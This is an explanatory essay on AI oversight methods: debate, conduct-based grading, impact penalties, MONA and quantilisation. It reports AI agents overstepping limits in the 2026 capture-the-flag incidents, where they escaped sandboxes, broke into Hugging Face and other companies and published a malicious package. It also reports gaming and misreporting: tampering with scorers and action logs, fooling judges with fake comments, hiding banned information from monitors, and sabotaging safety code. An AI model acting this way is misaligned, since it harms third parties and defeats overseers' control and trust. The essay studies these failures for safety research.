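In earlier work, people who could read the stories answered 89 per cent of such questions correctly, so debate made up for most of what the human judges had missed. The researchers also generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This made model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, as the researchers who proposed debate in 2018 had hoped. But the result depends on the marked quotations, because without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

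Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. When the debaters could read an article and the judge could not, debate again helped every judge except the weakest, but showing the judge the article worked better. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge already had all the information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but that is a low standard because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a more useful comparison, the model chose which side to argue, and judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers when an opponent had replied.

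A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), suggests why the results vary. It paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic made no difference in two pairs. In the other three it improved the judge's verdicts, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions in advance.

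Competitive debate may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse.

The largest recent study of human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants had no hidden text to ask about. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half had started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single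 consultant made no significant difference. People can evidently change their minds for good reasons, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

Most of the weaker AI judges in the study showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, which could be due to chance. This matters because training would require millions of debates, too many for people to judge, so AI judges would have to handle most of them.

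### Training with an opponent

None of these experiments used models trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

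Without Bob, the judge's scores rose while Alice's accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost all her solutions contained comments like this. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy for developers who have no answer key.

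Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. With a weaker judge he invented quotations and put false accusations in capital letters. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that, unless developers restrict the players, debate training probably leads them to fool the judge. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Nobody has yet shown that the benefits extend to questions without a checkable answer.

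### What an opponent can add to a plan

Debate seems most useful against hidden facts and bad reasoning. Suppose Alice proposes the childcare subsidy with the best predicted employment after six quarters. Bob could point to the paragraph under which employers are paid for exactly six quarters, and the judge could read it. Bob would have much more trouble exposing a trick that relies on physics no person knows, because the decisive fact might remain inaccessible in Christiano's sense.

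Debate cannot reveal a result before it happens. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and nobody can yet check how today's infants will be doing in 20 years. The debaters could argue over a simulation of those years, but a dishonest one could choose a lucky outcome for every event. Twenty events that each have an even chance look plausible one at a time, yet all twenty happen together only about once in a million runs. An honest opponent could answer with a less lucky run, but a dishonest opponent could do the same to a reasonable forecast. The 2018 paper left this problem open. The 2023 protocol can handle judgements that vary at random, but someone must still be able to supply those judgements.

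Debate also cannot create a missing comparison group. If Joan McCord had had records only for the treated boys, Bob could have pointed out the gap but not filled it. And if two honest debaters in Oregon had agreed on all the facts, the judge would still have had to choose between capping teeth and treating appendicitis. Adding judges, as Carro and colleagues did, improves accuracy only when the question has a correct answer.

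Supporters of debate can reply that people rarely wait for such certainty. Irving and colleagues compare their method to legal argument, in which experts explain technical matters to juries that know nothing about them. Legislators also pass laws based on the best available arguments about their consequences, long before those consequences are known. A judge of AI plans might only need to know which plan the current evidence best supports. Debaters may also win by successfully defending the claim that nobody knows the answer.

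This is a good reply. Debate can identify missing evidence even when it cannot supply it, as the heart drugs of the 1980s illustrate. Before the trial, an opponent could have pointed out that nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, even though the opponent could not have proved that encainide and flecainide would kill patients. Any doctor could have confirmed that this evidence was missing, and a sensible judge would then have asked for a trial before approving widespread use.

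Courts and parliaments, however, consider only a few proposals at a time. If a debate wrongly approved only 1 per cent of harmful plans, a search that submitted 10,000 of them would still get about 100 approved. Debate has an advantage over a fixed reward model, because the critic can improve as the planner does. But Kenton and colleagues needed the answers to the mathematics problems to tell that their critic was helping. Nobody would have an answer key for 10,000 childcare plans to show whether Bob was exposing bad plans or had learned to bluff.

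## Checkable goals pursued by harmful means: the cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

If nobody can supply an answer key for plans, developers could restrict strong search to tasks that come with one, but an agent can still do harm while working on such a task. In 2026, AI agents working on capture-the-flag exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. In these cybersecurity exercises, the examiner hides a secret string of characters, the flag, and the agent has to break into a computer or program to retrieve it. Another program can then instantly compare the agent's answer with the right one.

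### The exercise that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July, when the company tested whether an unreleased research model could find and exploit particular flaws in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. It left out the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the most the model could do.

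No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck turned a shared service for installing software into an unauthorised message board, then used flaws in the service to reach the internet. From there they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

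Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting anything. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, and inferred that the scorer might reject their answers. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so as to trick it or tamper with it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag. Most of the agents already had a correct flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

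Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network three days later and connected the two events on 20 July. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run.

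### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and disclosed a fourth on 9 September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. They told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, it did.

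Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target and attacked a real company with almost the same name, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and broke into a neighbouring system instead. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so failed, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

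Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database. Early on, Claude had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

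Anthropic's September assessment tested how Mythos 5 had reached that conclusion. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be real about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to the plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it outright that the host was real stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

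Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and it almost never questioned that assumption.

### What a better verifier could have fixed

The reports describe several causes, only some of which concern verification. Anthropic's accidental internet connection and the flaws in OpenAI's software service were containment failures that no scoring rule could have fixed.

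The scorer recorded only whether an agent had captured the flag, not how. Checking the method as well might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents believed that such a check existed and attacked partly to defeat it. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to exploit, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions. A stricter scorer would have measured the model's skill more accurately without making the agents any safer.

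The scores used in training probably mattered more, since they shape how a model behaves. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found tasks that had rewarded break-ins. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Both checks recorded the task as complete. This is worse than ordinary test-suite errors, because the result was correct and only the method was wrong. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

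Both companies are now trying to reward good conduct as well as results. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that consider how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken. Anthropic deliberately makes some training tasks impossible and rewards only agents that accept failure. It compared two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first half of this training, scoring each for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The version that then trained on a wider range of tasks about respecting limits averaged about 2.8, and the released version averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early tasks of this kind out of the released version's training, which it did partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and staff found the version without them more usable.

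Better scoring in training could therefore reduce the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But a grader of conduct can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors, another AI model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions.

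### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead a model to behave badly in unrelated situations. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do other harmful things, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations but not in all of its work as an agent.

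When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules more generally, while one that has permission learns only a way to do the task. The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, so it does not show how often such misconduct arises in normal training.

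Anthropic's September assessment also includes a test closer to the incidents, a simplified simulation of the route to Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested attacked it, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs.

Framing can also make behaviour worse. In another set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and in every one of those runs it had described the systems or the people in them as fake. It seems to have treated the belief that nothing was real as permission to cause harm. The result is hard to interpret because the belief was correct in the simulation, but in the July incident it was false.

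### When a goal leaves something out

A grader can penalise only the harms that someone thought to include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that leaving even one thing people value out of a machine's goal can be enough to cause unlimited loss. In their model, people's welfare $U$ rises with each of several goods, but resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can have more of one good without giving up some of another. The machine maximises a fixed goal that rises with some of the goods and omits the rest.

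The theorem needs two conditions. First, for any level of welfare $u$, the set of possible worlds with welfare of at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one common reason this holds. Second, at least one of the omitted goods must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete goal eventually lowers people's welfare below any given level.

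Suppose a government divides a fixed childcare budget between places, $x$, and quality, $y$, with $x + y = 2$. Zero stands for an ordinary level of each, and a negative $y$ means that nurseries save money by becoming worse than ordinary. Let welfare be

$$U = 2 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y},$$

so that each extra unit of either good is worth half as much as the one before. A search receives a score for places only.

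| Places (the score) | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −2 | −2.06 |
| 6 | −4 | −14.02 |

The search helps at first, because places are scarce and quality is high. After that, the loss of quality from each added place outweighs the benefit, and welfare falls without limit while the score keeps rising. If inspectors closed every nursery with quality below zero, the search would have to stop at two places, and families would be no worse off than when it started.

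A capture-the-flag task does not fit the theorem exactly, because a flag is either right or wrong, and an agent certain of success would have nothing more to gain. The agents at OpenAI were not certain, so they kept working after they had the answer. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. This description fits Christiano's argument that training produces models that pursue high scores, though it does not show that they would do so outside a test.

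Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold constant every good that the score leaves out, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. In the example, keeping quality at 2 would leave no budget for extra places. The other is for people to keep revising the goal, rewarding places until quality matters more and then switching or stopping. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. At OpenAI, the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, but the alert that led the company to stop them came 11 days after they set up their new message board.

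### Why side effects are hard to penalise

Nobody has a complete list of the goods to hold constant. Researchers have therefore tried penalising change in general, so that an agent in state $s_t$ earns

$$R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the world is from a baseline $b_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The difficulty is choosing the baseline.

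If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) illustrates this with a sushi restaurant, where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, an agent that earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that undoing an action this way may itself cause harm.

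A narrower baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline gives the agent no reason to put the vase back. However, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that it also gives the agent no reason to undo effects that people would want undone. For example, an agent that had lit a fire to do its job would have no incentive to put it out. Doing nothing is also not always safe, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) observes. For example, a car whose driver does nothing at 110 kilometres an hour will soon crash.

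*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the narrower baseline and penalises only negative effects, so someone has to decide which effects are negative. Every baseline except the starting state also depends on a counterfactual. The counterfactual is easy to establish for a break-in, because Hugging Face knows that OpenAI's agents should not have been in its systems, but estimating what would have happened without a childcare subsidy may take a large trial, as it did for Cabot's boys.

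### The case for ordinary engineering

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude to attack a target and said there was no internet access, but had left the internet connected. Much of the later evidence supports this reading. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with a firm note that access was prohibited, the model left the real company alone every time. When they told the research model it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

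OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. Using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the research model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company's current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the simulated exercises where Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 per cent of runs, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent respectively.

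By September, Anthropic no longer thought the configuration error was a sufficient explanation. It described the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment, though not of a new kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Clear instructions also help less than one would hope. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and got out through previously unknown flaws.

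The engineering view is probably right that isolation, clear limits, live monitoring and a way to give up would have prevented most of the damage. But these protections all come from outside the goal, so this view also implies that a checkable goal is not safe on its own. The protections are also easier to provide for a cybersecurity exercise, which can run entirely in a sandbox, than for a childcare subsidy, which has no effect until it reaches real families.

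## Limiting what the search optimises: myopic training and quantilisation

Sandboxes and monitors restrain an agent from outside, but developers can also restrain the search itself, so that it has fewer chances to exploit whatever faults the verifier has. The most developed proposal of this kind is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced at Google DeepMind.

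MONA targets cheating that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect an undeserved reward later. It does not address single-step cheating, such as giving a flattering answer. The DeepMind team thinks multi-step cheating is the more serious problem, because early actions can corrupt the evidence people use to judge later ones and a long plan can lead into situations nobody understands. Methods such as debate try to expand the range of strategies people can evaluate, while MONA tries to remove the agent's incentive to go outside that range.

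### Removing later rewards from the objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return credited to an action includes the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and an overseer's approval, $r^A$. If $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, the two returns for an action at step $i$ are

$$G_i^{\text{ordinary}} = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T, \qquad G_i^{\text{MONA}} = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

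At each step the agent acts, and the overseer, who may be a person or another model, forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions with high forecasts. What happens afterwards can affect the scores of later actions, but not the score of this one. Although training optimises only one step at a time, the overseer looks further ahead, so the agent can still learn a long plan if each step looks promising to the overseer.

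Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If it writes thorough tests, it gets a reward of 0.09 for the tests and 0.60 for the program. If it writes trivial tests, it gets 0.08 for the tests but 1.00 for the program, because any program passes them. Ordinary training with no discount adds the two rewards, giving 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.08 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the reward for the tests counts when the agent is choosing which tests to write, so it learns to write thorough ones. The overseer only needs to rate the trivial tests slightly lower, even without realising that they are part of a trick.

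### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training on three tasks designed to make cheating tempting and easy to see. In the two tasks that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both kinds of training used the same scoring and differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier actions.

In one of these, the test-writing task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a second model graded whether they were correct. The first model then wrote a program and was rewarded according to how many of those tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA agent on self-written tests, but lower on separate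 tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent also tried trivial tests during training, but did not learn to prefer them.

The podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers. He pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give MONA no reason to avoid them. Lindner agreed that the grader probably also scored thorough tests slightly higher, and said the team had not tried a grader that didn't. He thinks human overseers would also favour thorough tests, since ten identical tests look odd. So MONA's success here probably depended partly on the overseer's vague sense of what good work looks like.

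For the second task, the researchers generated loan applications in which the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the right decision only 70 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted a model that ignored nationality. The model first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The model then decided from the summary alone. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

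The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. But the ordinary agent may have hidden the information for some reason other than evading the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

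The third task used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera would detect it and end the round. But the agent earned a point for every box, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. For MONA, the researchers based the approval for each move on how well an expert who behaved as intended would do from the resulting position. Such an expert would never push in a second box, so blocking the camera gained no approval.

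*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tabulates the data released from the neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did what was intended 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did what was intended 99.9 per cent of the time. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheating.

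They also varied how many future steps counted towards an action's value. Agents that looked far enough ahead began to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, very short-sighted agents became less competent, but looking a few steps further ahead could make up for this. Even with these errors, the agent did the job without cheating across a fairly wide range, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps. He was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but considers random errors fairly harmless compared with a systematic bias in the overseer's judgement.

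### What the overseer must not know

The approval has to be a forecast, because basing it on results can bring the cheating back. This happened in a variant of the loan experiment, where a frozen copy of the model read each summary and the approval depended on whether that copy decided correctly. The copy responded to tone, so the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though its training was still myopic.

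Better forecasters can cause the same problem. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer sets the approval using a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the agent will do. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score without having to say why. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

Filan said the danger arises when an overseer foresees that an action will pay off later but not how the agent will get the payoff. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff won't reward the action, and neither will one who sees that the payoff will come dishonestly. Lindner thinks it is uncommon to foresee the payoff but not the method when a person simply thinks through what will happen. Filan's counterexample was an AI that sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal. The overseer can reasonably expect the goal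 to be met without knowing how.

With MONA, training an agent to propose a childcare subsidy would not have to wait 20 years for results. The drawback is that no result would ever correct the overseer's forecasts. The agent would gain nothing by manipulating the employment figures that people would later use to judge its plan, but it would still benefit from making its proposal sound better than it was.

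### Supervising the process

MONA resembles an older idea, often put as "supervise process, not outcomes". Ought (2022), a research organisation that built its systems this way, compared two ways of training an AI to advise a business. The first trains it on the returns that followed its decisions about trades, products and hiring, while the second trains it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges to be good before the results are known. A compromise is for people to pick several decisions that look equally good and let an opaque predictor of long-term results choose among them.

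"Process supervision" now usually means something weaker. According to Lindner, developers who use it mostly reward each step of a model's reasoning but still train the model to maximise the sum of those rewards. The ordinary agents in the DeepMind experiments show why this isn't enough. The loan agent was scored on its summary, and it learned to write one that satisfied the monitor while also carrying the forbidden information. Rewarding each step changes what the overseer looks at, but an agent trained on the total can still use one step to set up a dishonest gain in another.

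Farquhar and colleagues apply the point to an imaginary agent trained to make money online, which discovers it can send ransomware by email. A simple scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then add a penalty for the scanner's alarms to an ordinary reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to taking a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Under MONA, compressing the code would be rewarded only if the overseer thought it a useful step.

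### The cost in missed ideas

A MONA agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer does not foresee its value. The standard example is the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, played by DeepMind's program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on experts' approval would probably never have learned it.

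The loss comes from the overseer, not from short-sightedness itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal strategy if approval perfectly reflects how well the best possible player would do from each position. If approval reflects how well a particular expert would do, MONA does at least as well as that expert, and often better, because the agent can pick the action that leads to the position from which the expert would do best.

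Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the famous move makes the loss in capability look larger than it is. Lee took the move seriously when he returned to the board, and commentators began to understand it fairly quickly. Some of AI's opening moves were harder to appreciate, but people could often see their point after playing out about ten moves of a game that typically lasts 200. Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and thought the program might become significantly superhuman while still missing some exceptional moves.

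Heath tested a less ideal overseer on the camera task. The agent received approval from simple models trained on examples to predict good behaviour and cheating, rather than from an expert's exact forecasts. With the best of these overseers, it never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. More training might improve performance or bring back the cheating. An agent that fails this often also has few opportunities to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

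Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discussed other ways to recover performance with readers of their blog post about MONA. One reader suggested that a weaker, trusted model should make the decisions and be trained on the results, while a stronger model was trained only to give advice the weaker one would approve. They replied that a weaker model trained on results would learn to accept all the stronger model's advice, and would stop restraining it. Another suggestion was to score the stronger model's step by how well a frozen weaker model did after taking over, but that is very similar to the variant of the loan experiment in which cheating returned. Using debate to help the overseer judge each step looks more promising because it improves the overseer's forecast without using the results, though it also brings in debate's own weaknesses.

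### Quantilisation

MONA limits how far ahead a search looks, while quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits how strongly it selects for high scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The highest-scoring plan might well cause one.

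A quantiliser begins with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans human experts would write. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. When $q$ is 1 it imitates the experts, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes more like an ordinary search for the top score.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the trusted distribution. The best fraction has total probability $q$, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each plan inside by $1/q$ and reduces the rest to zero. The quantiliser's probability of choosing any plan, $Q(a)$, is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. If $h(a)$ is the harm a plan does, and is never negative, then

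$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be from choosing one of the experts' plans at random. If one in a million of those plans causes a disaster and $q$ is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. This limit holds however wrong the score is, even if its errors are heavy-tailed.

The loss can be small. The table uses the earlier model of a noisy verifier, in which true values and errors are normally distributed with equal spread.

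| Fraction $q$ | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster | Expected true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 |

Moving from the best thousandth to the best hundredth gives up about a fifth of the value and makes the limit on disaster ten times stricter. But the limit also applies to brilliant plans. If experts would write a plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with $q$ of 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten million. The quantiliser can reliably find the better plans that people already write, but not a plan like AlphaGo's move.

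*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise those points leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation on all three tasks, but one clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball, although pinball was the only task where the theory gave any guarantee.

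Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the score leaving out only harms. If it also leaves out benefits, the experts' plans might look safe on average because the great unmeasured good some do offsets the great unmeasured harm others do. The top-scoring fraction might then contain only the harmful plans.

### Poor baselines and repeated choices

If one in 200 plans from the trusted baseline is disastrous, setting $q$ to 0.01 only limits the chance of choosing a disastrous plan to 50 per cent, which gives little protection. Developers could use an automatic filter to remove dangerous plans before selection, but it would miss some. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes how, in language models, limiting selection stops the search from greatly amplifying a filter's mistakes but does not remove the mistakes already in the baseline.

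Repetition weakens the guarantee further. A thousand separate decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, together have a chance of nearly 10 per cent. The problem is much worse if the choices build on one another. Suppose a disaster requires the same kind of risky choice ten times in a row, and experts make that choice 10 per cent of the time. They would cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. If the risky choice always scores highest, a quantiliser with $q$ of 0.1 will make it every time and cause the disaster on every attempt.

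Selecting among complete ten-step plans instead would limit the chance to one in a billion, because the factor of ten would apply only once. But people would then need a trusted distribution of complete plans, including how each would respond to events. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for sequences of decisions, but it requires the harms to satisfy an independence assumption. A plan that works by combining harmless-looking steps might well violate that assumption.

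How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, as one writer noted in a reply to a reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling approximates a quantiliser without special training. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ candidates drawn, so the selection can multiply its probability by at most $n$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes restraining best-of-$n$ differently, by lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. This should remove many overrated answers, but it would also penalise good ideas that are unfamiliar.

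### Can restrained systems keep up?

Christiano argues that people who can aim only at checkable goals will fall behind. The same argument applies to people who use restrained systems. If a company that restrains its AI loses to one that doesn't, the restraint may protect nobody.

A restrained system nearly always scores lower than an unrestrained one, because ordinary training maximises the score and MONA does not. For proofs and Go, where the score is reliable, the lower score means worse performance, and the restraint adds little safety. When the score is unreliable, some of the unrestrained system's lead doesn't reflect better work, as with the agent that wrote its own tests. A developer might not know whether the score is reliable without a better measure, such as the tests the DeepMind researchers kept back.

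A reader of the blog post divided tasks by how hard it is to recognise a good idea. If that is easy, MONA might match the best unrestrained models. If it is hard, but still easier than having the idea, MONA might fall somewhat behind. If it is even harder than having the idea, the overseer's approval is of little use and the agent adds almost nothing. Lindner thinks good research ideas are easier to recognise than to have. He often recognises a student's proposal as excellent when he would never have thought of it himself, so he expects that his feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he does. He claims only that such an agent could be good enough to provide many of the benefits of an unrestrained one, including automated work on alignment, not that it would perform as well.

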